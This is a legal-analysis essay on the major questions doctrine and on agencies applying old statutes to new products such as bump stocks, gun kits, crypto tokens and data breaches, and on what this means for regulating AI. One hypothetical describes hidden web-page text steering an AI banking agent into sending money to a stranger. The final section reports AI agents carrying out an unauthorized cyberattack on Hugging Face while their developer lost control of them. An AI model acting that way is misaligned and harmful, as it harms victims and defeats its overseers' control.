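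Gorsuch accused Kagan of inconsistency, since she had read broad language generously in the cases on power plants and student loans and, he argued, was now using the doctrine under another name. Levin finds the charge odd, because judges often read one broad statute more generously than another when the context differs. Levin has a fair point, but Gorsuch is right that the two methods rely on much of the same evidence. A president or an agency claiming a new power under an old statute will have to explain to both groups of justices why the power went unused for so long.

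Gorsuch and Barrett both accept the doctrine but disagree about what it is. They argue over a hypothetical that Barrett introduced in the student loan case. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and she takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thinks it is common sense that the parent did not authorize the trip. She argues that a reasonable reader likewise expects Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself, and that courts should read statutes with that in mind. Gorsuch replies that the trip plainly was fun, so the words alone do not exclude it. In his view, the babysitter needed clearer permission because she was using someone else's authority.

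This disagreement could decide a close case. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, partly because once a court has given the president a power, the president can veto any bill to take it back, so Congress can rarely recover it. He would require a clear grant even where the executive has a strong argument from the statute's ordinary meaning. Barrett would not set aside the most natural reading of a statute, and she would accept less explicit evidence that Congress granted a power.

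Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. His best argument was that the majority's reading produces an odd result. Nobody disputed that IEEPA lets a president block all imports from China in an emergency, yet under the ruling he cannot impose even a one-dollar tariff on them. The majority answered that tariffs are different in kind because they raise money for the Treasury. That is a good reason to doubt that "regulate" includes tariffs, but it does not explain why Congress would want a president to have the harsher power without the milder one.

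Kavanaugh also thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a specialized appeals court upheld it under an earlier law that also gave the president power to "regulate" imports. Congress used the same words in IEEPA two years after that decision. The majority replied that one ruling from a lower court did not settle what the words meant. Nixon had also originally relied on other statutes, and his government turned to the earlier law only when it had to defend the tariff in court.

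### How strong the doctrine is now

Levin concludes that the major questions doctrine may now matter less than it seemed to. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that the case would have been decided differently without the doctrine. Barrett described her version of it as ordinary interpretation, which in Levin's view leaves her support for the doctrine "nominal at best".

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the day of the ruling. It stressed that the plurality applied the doctrine directly to a president and refused exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs. The law firm expects challengers to use this reasoning against sanctions, export restrictions and other measures that rest on broad statutes.

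Both views are partly right, because the doctrine's strength depends on the subject. Six justices still support it in domestic cases, since the three dissenters accept it too. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent and agreed that the tariffs were important enough to trigger it. He did not argue that presidents are exempt. Levin's point about Barrett matters mainly where the most natural reading of a statute favors the agency. Barrett might then side with Kagan's group, which would still need a fifth vote.

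Courts are also unlikely to relax the clear-grant requirement for emergency statutes in domestic cases. Only three justices rejected an emergency exception in the tariff case, but a majority had already rejected a similar argument in the student loan case.

The major questions doctrine is much weaker in foreign affairs. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply it there: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept it at all. So Arnold & Porter's advice that foreign affairs is "not a safe harbor" is too confident as a prediction. A president may still lose such a case, as Trump did, but the challengers will probably have to win on the statute's ordinary meaning.

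Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies Gorsuch's approach to technology. The approach depends on whether a president would have any constitutional power to act without the statute. For exports of chips with clear military uses, a president might rely on his role as commander in chief. For civilian AI and cloud computing, he would have only the statute, so Del Terzo considers those controls more open to legal challenge. But Congress replaced the emergency basis for export controls with a more specific law in 2018, which makes the controls easier to defend than the tariffs.

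IEEPA could still be used against some AI risks. The Court did not define the limits of the power to "regulate" imports, and the Act expressly lets a president block or prohibit transactions. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve foreign-owned property, so the Act would normally not cover an American company's release of its own model to American customers. IEEPA also has an exception for information and informational materials, and Del Terzo recalls that courts relied on it to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A foreign developer could argue that the exception also covers a model's weights.

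### What courts look for

The cases do not provide a formula, and the justices group the considerations differently. Four of them recur:

- **Economic size.** Courts look at the money involved and at how much of the economy the claimed power would reach. A large enough effect usually brings the doctrine into play but does not decide the case, as the ruling on health care workers shows.
- **Novelty.** A power that nobody found in a statute for decades is suspect, especially if officials used the statute often for other things.
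- **Mismatch with the agency's expertise.** Courts doubt that Congress gave a decision to an agency whose usual work lies elsewhere. The tariffs raised little concern on this point, since presidents have long set tariffs under other laws, but they failed anyway.
- **Congress's own activity.** Courts ask whether Congress has granted similar powers in explicit terms, made separate laws on the subject or repeatedly refused to act.

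The statute's words can outweigh all four. Kavanaugh insisted that Congress need not use "magic words", and Gorsuch agreed that Congress could have authorized tariffs without using the word "tariff". But both would require clearer language when the claimed power is large.

### Two hypothetical measures on AI

Suppose the FTC issued a rule requiring companies to get a license from the agency before releasing a frontier model. It would reason that releasing an unlicensed model is an "unfair" practice, which broadly means conduct likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

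Nearly every factor would weigh against this rule. The FTC would decide which companies could sell the most capable AI systems, and when, which would affect every industry that uses them. The FTC has used its consumer protection power to stop harmful practices, not to license a technology. Its staff know a great deal about fraud, advertising and privacy, but judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires different expertise. An agency with more technical expertise could better answer that objection, but would still need a statute that supported licensing.

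Congress normally grants licensing powers explicitly, as it does tariff powers, and this also counts against the rule. The FTC Act has no application process for a model license, no safety standard for granting one and no threshold for deciding which models need one, so the FTC would have to invent all three. The EPA was in a worse position in 2014 in one respect, because its new threshold contradicted numbers in the statute, but in both cases Congress seems not to have designed the law for the program. The pending AI bills add little to this argument because they are recent, and their failure so far is not the repeated refusal that the Court counted against the EPA in *West Virginia*.

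A court would therefore probably reject the license, and might not need the major questions doctrine to do so, because a power to forbid unfair practices does not naturally include a power to decide in advance who may sell a product.

Now suppose one company sells an AI agent that manages customers' bank accounts. The company knows that hidden text on a web page can make the agent send money to a stranger, but it keeps selling the agent without fixing the fault or warning anyone. The FTC orders the company to stop selling the agent until it fixes the fault.

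The order would cost the company money but would not affect the rest of the industry. The FTC has issued orders against individual companies for more than a century, and it routinely acts to prevent financial losses to consumers. Congress gave it power over unfair practices in general terms so that it could deal with new ones. The FTC would still have to prove the injury and show that customers could not reasonably avoid it, but it would probably not need a special grant of authority over AI.

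An order that names only one company can still fail in court. The order in *Bunte Brothers* named one company, and the FTC lost partly because its theory would have reached local businesses everywhere. The agent case is easier because the theory is limited to a known fault that harms customers. If the FTC instead argued that selling any model with unknown dangers is unfair, the theory would cover every frontier developer, and a court could treat even an order against one company as a major question.

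The terms of the order matter for the same reason. An order requiring the company to get the FTC's approval before releasing any future model would act as a licensing requirement for that company. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a handful of such orders could amount to the licensing system that the FTC could not create by rule. An order to fix the known fault and show that the fix works would be much easier to defend.

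## Gun kits, bump stocks and crypto tokens: new products under old definitions

The power plant and tariff cases depended on what the government wanted to do. In other cases, everyone agrees that the agency has the power it is using, and the dispute is whether a product invented after the statute fits the statute's definition. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) recently took two such disputes to the Supreme Court. It had departed from its earlier practice in both, but lost the first and won the second.

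### Bump stocks

Congress has restricted machineguns since 1934. The National Firearms Act defines a machinegun as a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot", without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". An ordinary semiautomatic rifle does not qualify, because the shooter has to pull the trigger again for each shot.

A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder with a casing that lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the gun back, away from the finger. The forward push then bumps the trigger into the finger again and fires the next shot. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) puts the rate at 400 to 800 rounds a minute. A professional sport shooter can fire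 180 without the device, and a military M16 in automatic mode fires 700 to 950.

ATF had concluded more than ten times, under several administrations, that bump stocks do not turn rifles into machineguns. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none passed. ATF reversed itself in a 2018 rule that gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks or face prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who favored a ban, warned that the rule rested on a "dubious analysis" and that only legislation would work. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued.

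He won by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion explains how an AR-15 rifle fires a single shot. Pulling the trigger releases a spring-loaded hammer, which strikes the firing pin. As the gun reloads itself, the disconnector catches the hammer and holds it, so the gun cannot fire again until the shooter lets the trigger move forward. A machinegun version of the rifle has an extra part that releases the hammer again while the trigger stays back. A bump stock adds no such part. It speeds up the ordinary cycle, so in the majority's view each shot still needs its own "function of the trigger".

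The majority also held that the gun does not fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with the right amount of force. ATF had accepted a similar argument about the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds down the trigger and works the pump. ATF hurt its case more by agreeing that an unmodified semiautomatic rifle is not a machinegun, even though a skilled shooter can bump-fire one.

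Sotomayor took the "function of the trigger" to be the shooter's act that starts the firing. She had good evidence from 1934, when the president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase to Congress and treated it as equivalent to a single pull of the trigger. She called the case "not a hard case", while Justice Samuel Alito saw "simply no other way" to read the statute than the majority's. Both overstated how clear the statute is, since the two sides relied on the same dictionary definitions and the answer depends on whether "function" describes what the trigger does or what the shooter does with it.

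Alito also conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. That did not help ATF, because Congress had defined machineguns by how they fire when it could have used rate of fire. Alito added that Congress might already have banned bump stocks if ATF had kept to its earlier view. This is speculation, but an agency that stretches a statute can reduce the pressure on Congress to act and then lose in court, leaving neither a regulatory ban nor a statutory one.

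### Kits of gun parts

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to get licenses, keep sales records, run background checks and put serial numbers on their products. When Congress passed it, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Cheaper materials and 3D printing changed that, and companies began selling kits of parts for buyers to finish themselves. Some sellers argued that the kits were not "firearms", so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

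In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to kits that a buyer can readily turn into working guns. The rule also covered some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism. A federal appeals court held that the Act could never cover a kit, however complete. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

The 1968 definition is much looser than the one for machineguns. It covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion applied these words to a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". An ATF tester who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos.

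Gorsuch first had to show that an unassembled kit could be a "weapon." He reasoned that people often name a manufactured object by its purpose before it is finished, for example by calling a box of IKEA parts a table. The statute is better evidence, because it lists a starter gun, which normally fires only blanks, as a weapon. Someone with no special knowledge may need up to an hour to convert one to fire bullets. If a starter gun counts before anyone converts it, a kit that takes 21 minutes to assemble can count too.

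Thomas, now in dissent, accused the majority of rewriting the statute and made a serious argument from history. A 1938 law had treated "any part or parts" of a gun as a firearm, and the 1968 Act replaced those words with "frame or receiver". Congress seemed to have narrowed the law, and ATF was now widening it again. Gorsuch agreed that the Act does not reach every gun part, but he pointed out that this does not settle how far the Act does reach or prove that no kit is ever covered.

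The ruling is also narrow because the challengers attacked the rule as a whole, before ATF had enforced it against anyone, and accepted that they would lose if it was valid for at least some products. Gorsuch compared the harder cases to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. At some point a kit is too incomplete to be a weapon, but the Court did not decide where that point is. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the opinion but worried about businesses that could not tell whether the law covered their products. He was partly reassured because most penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law.

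### Why the two gun cases came out differently

Four justices (Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Chief Justice John Roberts and Amy Coney Barrett) were in the majority both times, so a change of judges does not explain the results. The main difference is the wording of the statutes. The 1934 definition specifies a mechanism, and a bump stock produces nearly the same effect through a different one. The 1968 definition depends on what a weapon is for and how easily someone can make it work, and a new way of selling guns does not change either.

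ATF also changed its position more sharply on bump stocks than on unfinished frames. It had said for years that bump stocks were legal, and then said the opposite. But it had long treated some unfinished frames as firearms, including some no more complete than the example before the Court, and the 2022 rule extended that practice to more products. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* objects that kits and partial frames had previously fallen outside the definition. That is too broad for frames, and even the challengers told the Court that they had no "quarrel" with ATF's earlier practice. Gorsuch cited the consistency of ATF's position as evidence of the statute's meaning, as *Loper Bright* allows.

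But neither agency history was decisive. The majority in *Cargill* would have reached the same result if ATF had never issued a ruling on bump stocks, because its argument rests on how the trigger works. It used the old rulings mainly to answer ATF's claim that the law would be ineffective if it left bump stocks out. That claim was hard to defend because ATF had itself read the law to exclude them for almost a decade.

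### Crypto tokens and a test from 1946

Securities law has an even broader definition. The Securities Act of 1933 lists many kinds of "security", from stocks and bonds to the "investment contract", a term it does not define. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove together with contracts under which it would tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that these sales were investment contracts because buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others. A scheme for selling property can therefore be a security even when the property itself is not.

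The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied the *Howey* test to crypto tokens, which are digital assets traded on a shared electronic ledger. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American platform for trading them, for operating as an exchange, broker and clearing agency without registering. The SEC named 13 tokens as securities, including CHZ, which gives sports fans access to votes on matters such as what players wear to warm up. According to the SEC, CHZ's developers also raised about $66 million from early buyers, promised to spend the money on expanding their platform, and advertised that demand for the token would rise as more teams joined.

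Coinbase replied that someone who buys a token on its platform has no contract with the developer, and so no investment contract. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, as other crypto defendants had. In a motion quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto Industry Bets on New Supreme Court Doctrine to Push SEC Out*, lawyers for a former Coinbase manager whom the SEC had charged with insider trading objected to the agency's attempt to "wring broad jurisdiction" over digital assets from "Depression-era securities laws".

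In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase*, District Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2024) held that the doctrine did not apply. She wrote that the crypto industry was too small a part of the economy to compare with electricity or the student debt program. She also found that the SEC was not claiming a new kind of power, because it had always used lawsuits to apply the securities laws to unfamiliar investments, including virtual shares in an enterprise that existed only online. If the SEC won, the sellers would have to follow the same rules as other sellers of securities.

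She followed *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023) in both respects. In that case, another judge of the same court refused to let a crypto company use the doctrine to disrupt the SEC's "routine work". The judge saw no sign that Congress wanted to keep the SEC from resolving hard questions about new technologies in markets that resemble securities markets.

The argument about size is weaker than the second argument, which would hold however big the industry became. Coinbase alone had more than 108 million customers and handled billions of dollars in trades a day, and an industry can grow. If size were the main reason, the SEC could lose its authority over a market by waiting until the market was large.

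Coinbase also argued that it had no fair notice. In May 2021 the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, had told Congress that "only Congress" could fill a gap in the agency's power over crypto exchanges. Courts can hold such testimony against an agency, as the tobacco case shows. But Failla weighed it against a longer record. The SEC had warned in 2017 that platforms trading certain tokens might have to register, and in 2019 it published a guide to applying *Howey* to digital assets. Coinbase had posted its own guide to the *Howey* test in 2016 and had later screened tokens for the risk that they were securities. It could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the test, even if it disputed the SEC's conclusion.

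Failla ruled before any trial and had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true. She let most of the case go ahead but dismissed a claim about Coinbase's software for storing tokens. No appeals court reviewed the decision, because the SEC dropped the case in February 2025, after a change of administration. The agency said it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and was not judging the merits of its claims. Paul Atkins, who became chairman that April, said in July 2025 that most crypto assets are not securities.

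The SEC's retreat was less complete than the EPA's attempt to give up its authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles, because dropping a lawsuit does not change what "investment contract" means. A future SEC could sue again unless Congress changed the law, but defendants could then quote Atkins's statement as well as Gensler's.

### Whether novelty should count against an agency

Legal scholars disagree about how suspicious courts should be when an agency applies an old law in a new way. Jody Freeman and David Spence defended the practice in a 2014 article, *Old Statutes, New Problems*. They argued that a polarized Congress rarely updates regulatory laws, so someone else has to adapt them to new conditions, and that agencies are better suited to this than courts. Their case for judicial deference has lost much of its legal force since *Loper Bright*, but their explanation of why agencies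 keep returning to old statutes still fits AI well.

Leah Litman's *Debunking Antinovelty* (2017) criticizes judges who treat the lack of similar earlier laws as a sign that Congress has exceeded its constitutional powers. Litman argues that a law can be new for many other reasons, such as that the problem is new or that earlier Congresses could not agree. An agency can make the same argument, which is strongest where the product did not exist before. It is weaker for the tariffs, since trade deficits were familiar long before 2025.

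Defenders of caution think this gives too little weight to who should update the law. After the ghost gun ruling, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued for making new laws when existing ones do not address a new situation, rather than pretending the old ones anticipated it. Alito's concurrence on bump stocks makes the same point more forcefully, because he accepted that the device was as lethal as a machinegun and still thought only Congress could act. The objection is sound where a statute's words do not fit the new product. But applying words that do fit, as with a starter gun or an orange grove scheme, does not amend the statute, because Congress chose language that covers things it had not seen.

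### A new object or a new kind of power

The difference between the gun and crypto cases and the tariff case helps predict when courts will demand a clear grant of authority. ATF wanted kit makers to do what other gun makers already did, and the SEC wanted Coinbase to register as stock exchanges do. Each agency was applying an established power to a new product. In the tariff case, the president claimed a kind of power that no one had previously found in the emergency statute, and applied it to ordinary imports.

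An agency that applies an old definition to a new object still has to show that the object fits, and ATF failed to do so with bump stocks. But the agency usually faces an ordinary dispute about words, without the extra burden of the major questions doctrine. The distinction between a new object and a new power does not always hold. Greenhouse gases were a new object under the EPA's old permit programs, but the Court treated covering them as a new power because it would have brought in millions more facilities.

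A frontier AI model is a new object, so an agency's authority is strongest when it does to a model or its developer what it already does to others. If a developer sold tokens and promised buyers profits from its future models, the SEC could apply *Howey* without any theory about AI. An agency that claimed a right to approve each training run would be asserting a new power, even if the model clearly fit some statutory definition. The bump stock case suggests that even laws that name AI can miss dangerous models. California's computing threshold defines a model by how its developer made it, much as the 1934 Act defines a machinegun by how its trigger works. If a developer reached the same capability with less computing than the threshold, a court following *Cargill* would probably hold that the model was outside the law, however dangerous it was.

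## Data breaches: how the FTC Act reached a harm it does not name

The gun and securities laws define the objects they cover. Section 5 of the FTC Act instead prohibits a type of conduct, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and names no particular product or hazard. Since 2005 the FTC has applied the ban on unfair practices to companies that left customers' data open to hackers, a danger that did not exist when Congress added the ban in 1938.

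Section 5 applies to most businesses. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists the exceptions, which include banks, airlines and common carriers. The section's two consumer-protection branches require different proof. To show deception, the FTC needs a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Unfairness requires no false statement, but the FTC must prove injury or likely injury. Under section 45(n) of the Code, it may call a practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

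- the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC wrote this test itself, under pressure. In 1964 it had listed three signs of unfairness: injury to consumers, conflict with public policy, and immoral or unscrupulous conduct. In 1978 it relied on the two looser signs when it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children. Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it for several days, and then barred it from spending money on new rules against advertising the agency considered unfair. Howard Beales, who later headed consumer protection at the agency, called its 1970s approach a ["misuse"](FTC) of its power.

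In December 1980 the FTC's five commissioners set out a narrower approach in a letter to two senators. They promised not to rely on immorality alone and made consumer injury the main question, subject to the three conditions that Congress put into the statute in 1994. They ruled out "trivial or merely speculative" harms, but added in a footnote that an injury can be substantial if it does a little harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". Most later disputes over data security were about whether a risk was significant or merely speculative.

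### Three break-ins at Wyndham

For years, companies settled when the FTC accused them of poor data security. According to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, the hotel group Wyndham was the first to fight. Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independent hotels and managed the computer systems that held their guests' card details.

The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) describes three attacks. In April 2008 hackers entered a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed passwords until they got into an administrator account at Wyndham. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers got in again and took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges. Late in 2009 a third attack exposed about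 69,000 customers of 28 hotels. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 customers and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had used no firewall at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the company that developed the system. Wyndham's privacy policy promised "industry standard practices". The FTC sued in 2012, alleging deception and unfairness, but the appeal concerned only unfairness.

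Wyndham warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that left banana peels on the floor. The court answered that a supermarket whose peels had tripped 619,000 customers should hardly be immune. Wyndham also argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. The court replied that a company can be responsible for harm it could foresee, even if a criminal is the more direct cause. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose AI model helps a criminal.

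Wyndham's better argument relied on the tobacco case. Congress had passed narrower laws on credit reports, financial institutions and children's websites, each giving the FTC specific duties over personal data. Wyndham said these laws would make no sense if the FTC already had general power over data security. The court found that each law added something to that power. The credit law required the FTC to issue rules, whereas Section 5 only allowed it to act. The financial law let it guard against mere "inconvenience" to customers, a lower standard than substantial injury. The children's law gave it a faster way to write rules. Unlike the tobacco laws, these laws did not conflict with the general power the FTC claimed.

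The FTC's past statements were harder to reconcile with its claim of authority. Bloomberg Law's *Impending Wyndham Ruling Leaves Some Questioning FTC Enforcement Power* notes that Wyndham cited a 2000 report in which the agency said it could not require companies to adopt "information practice policies". Wyndham also cited the FTC's requests for new legislation. The court read the 2000 statement as covering a wider set of duties, such as telling customers what data a company collects and letting them correct it. Companies could neglect those duties without injuring anyone. This reading is somewhat generous to the FTC, because the policies also included security. But the FTC had never denied that it could act when poor security caused real injury. The trial court had likewise found that the FTC had not taken a ["plain and resolute position"](EPIC) against its own authority, as the FDA had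 on tobacco.

Finally, Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice, the constitutional requirement that people be able to tell what a law forbids. It said the FTC should have spelled out the required security measures with "ascertainable certainty". But that standard applies when a court defers to an agency's interpretation, and Wyndham had insisted seven times that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The company was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. It had that notice because it could foresee that a court might find its security too weak for the risk, especially after the second attack. The FTC had also published a security guide in 2007 and an earlier complaint with very similar allegations. Because *Loper Bright* ended deference on the meaning of statutes, other companies will probably find it harder to demand the stricter standard.

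The ruling established that the FTC can treat poor security as unfair. But the court had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham settled later in 2015, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

### The file that LabMD leaked

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, was a harder case because nobody could show that a patient had suffered. According to Judge Gerald Tjoflat's 2018 opinion in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, someone had violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. For about ten months, the program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. LimeWire's network had two to five million users online at any given time.

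Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. In 2013, the FTC filed a complaint before an administrative law judge, an official who hears an agency's cases.

The judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD. Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016) explains that he read "likely" to mean highly probable. No patient had complained of harm, and there was no evidence that anyone except Tiversa had downloaded the file.

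The commissioners reversed his decision in 2016. They held that the disclosure was itself an injury to privacy and the exposure was likely to cause further harm. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision, Articulates Standard for Substantial Injury* describes their main precedent, a case about International Harvester tractors. In that case, the FTC had found it unfair not to warn of a risk below one in 100,000, because the result could be death or disfigurement. On this view, a small chance of a very large harm can count as "likely" injury.

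The commissioners also judged the risk as it stood when LabMD was careless, regardless of what happened afterward. AGG's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases* reports that they gave little weight to the lack of known victims because LabMD had never told patients about the leak. This reasonably explains the missing complaints, but it isn't evidence that identity thieves had found the file. The tractor case was stronger on this point because the tractors had already injured people.

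The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, suspended the FTC's order that November. It doubted that the law covered purely intangible harm. According to IAPP's *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case*, the court accepted that "likely" does not require a high probability but rejected a reading that would include a low one. That would make it difficult to treat a practice as unfair because it creates a small risk of catastrophe. But this view was preliminary, and the final ruling in 2018 did not settle the question, because the court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair and struck down the order for a different reason.

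The order required LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Tjoflat objected that the order did not forbid any specific act. He imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some measure. One expert would testify that a reasonable program needs the measure, another would disagree, and the judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return to ask for another measure, and the court would end up managing the business. He suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been enforceable.

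The two appeals courts' rulings can be reconciled, because a broad standard may be clear enough to judge what a company has already done yet too vague for an order that carries heavy penalties. But Tjoflat also wrote that an unfair practice must violate a policy already established in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. That requirement fits poorly with the 1980 letter, under which consumer injury could be enough by itself, and with the 1994 law, which forbids the FTC to rely primarily on public policy.

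Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar wording, so the ruling put them in doubt too. The FTC responded by writing more specific duties into later orders, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. An order to make an AI model "reasonably safe" would be open to the same objection.

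### Insecure cameras and no known victims

The FTC went further in its case against D-Link, which sold internet routers and home cameras. It alleged that the devices were easy to hack but did not identify anyone whose device had been hacked. In September 2017 James Donato, a federal judge in California, dismissed the unfairness claim because it was not enough to allege that D-Link had put customers at "risk". JD Supra quotes his objection that the FTC had alleged neither a monetary loss nor an actual incident in which sensitive data was exposed.

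Donato also suggested another way for the FTC to argue injury. According to Hogan Lovells' *Court trims FTC complaint asserting deception and unfairness claims*, he said that buying a device that is not reasonably secure could itself come close to substantial injury, since the customer would have paid for security and not received it. Three of the FTC's deception claims also survived, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*. The case ended in a settlement with no finding of liability, a point stressed in *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* by the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link.

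Donato's ruling does not bind other courts, and it is hard to reconcile with a statute that covers injury even when it is only "likely". Still, it shows that a false promise about safety is easier to challenge than a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### What the FTC can make a company do

In an investigation, the FTC can make broad demands for reports, as *Morton Salt* confirmed. If it finds a violation, it can bring a case before an administrative law judge and seek an order to stop the practice. It can also go directly to federal court and seek an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act. This is its fastest way to stop a harmful practice, but it has to persuade a judge that the company is violating the law or is about to.

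Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement that the FTC can enforce like any other order. A company may agree, often for 20 years, to duties that a court would not have imposed. But it usually admits nothing, so the settlement does not establish what the law requires of anyone else.

The FTC's main weakness is that it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. A company that violates a final order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation under the U.S. Code, now more than $50,000 after inflation adjustments, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The FTC can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do what it found unlawful in an earlier order, unless that was a consent order. Nearly all its data security cases settled, so it has had little chance to use this power.

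For decades the FTC also used Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion. It held that Section 13(b), which mentions only injunctions, does not authorize repayment, despite the FTC's long use of it for that purpose. The FTC can still seek repayment under another section. Where no rule covers the conduct, though, it must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is rarely true of careless security.

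A rule would solve part of this problem, because the FTC can seek penalties the first time a company knowingly violates one. But to issue a rule under Section 18 of the Act, the FTC must define the unfair practices specifically, show that they are widespread and hold hearings on disputed facts. It must also publish the exact text of the proposed rule and any alternatives. In August 2022 the FTC asked for comments on possible rules for data security and commercial surveillance, but by the end of 2024 it had not proposed one.

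### Cases instead of a rule

By August 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). A single rule might have taken years to write and would have given businesses one target to challenge in court. It would also have become outdated if it had listed the security measures of 2005. By starting with companies that had not taken basic precautions, the FTC built a record that helped it defeat Wyndham's claim that the company had been taken by surprise.

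This approach left companies uncertain about what the law required. After more than a decade of cases, they knew many practices that the FTC disliked but had few court rulings on how much security was enough. Courts had also not settled how probable an injury must be to count as "likely."

In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas propose that the FTC build on its approach to data security to address discrimination. They argue that the FTC could reach conduct that discrimination law mostly misses, such as selling biased hiring software to employers or selling a product that works worse for some groups.

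The proposal suits discrimination well, because biased software makes many decisions, and an investigator can measure the results and compare companies. The FTC would have fewer cases to learn from with catastrophic risks, since the first serious injury might be the disaster itself. It would have to rely on smaller incidents, test results or false safety claims, and a developer could cite *D-Link* against a case based on test results alone.

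## The FTC's 2026 investigation of frontier AI developers

In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI developers whose own systems had carried out hacks. Its data security cases had targeted companies that failed to keep hackers out.

The most serious incident became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that a large number of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, entered the platform without authorization. A Russian news report, MK.ru's *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026), puts the number at about 700 and adds that an independent review found OpenAI had lost control of them for a time. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026)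 reports that in late September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered it the company's most serious case of unexpected behavior.

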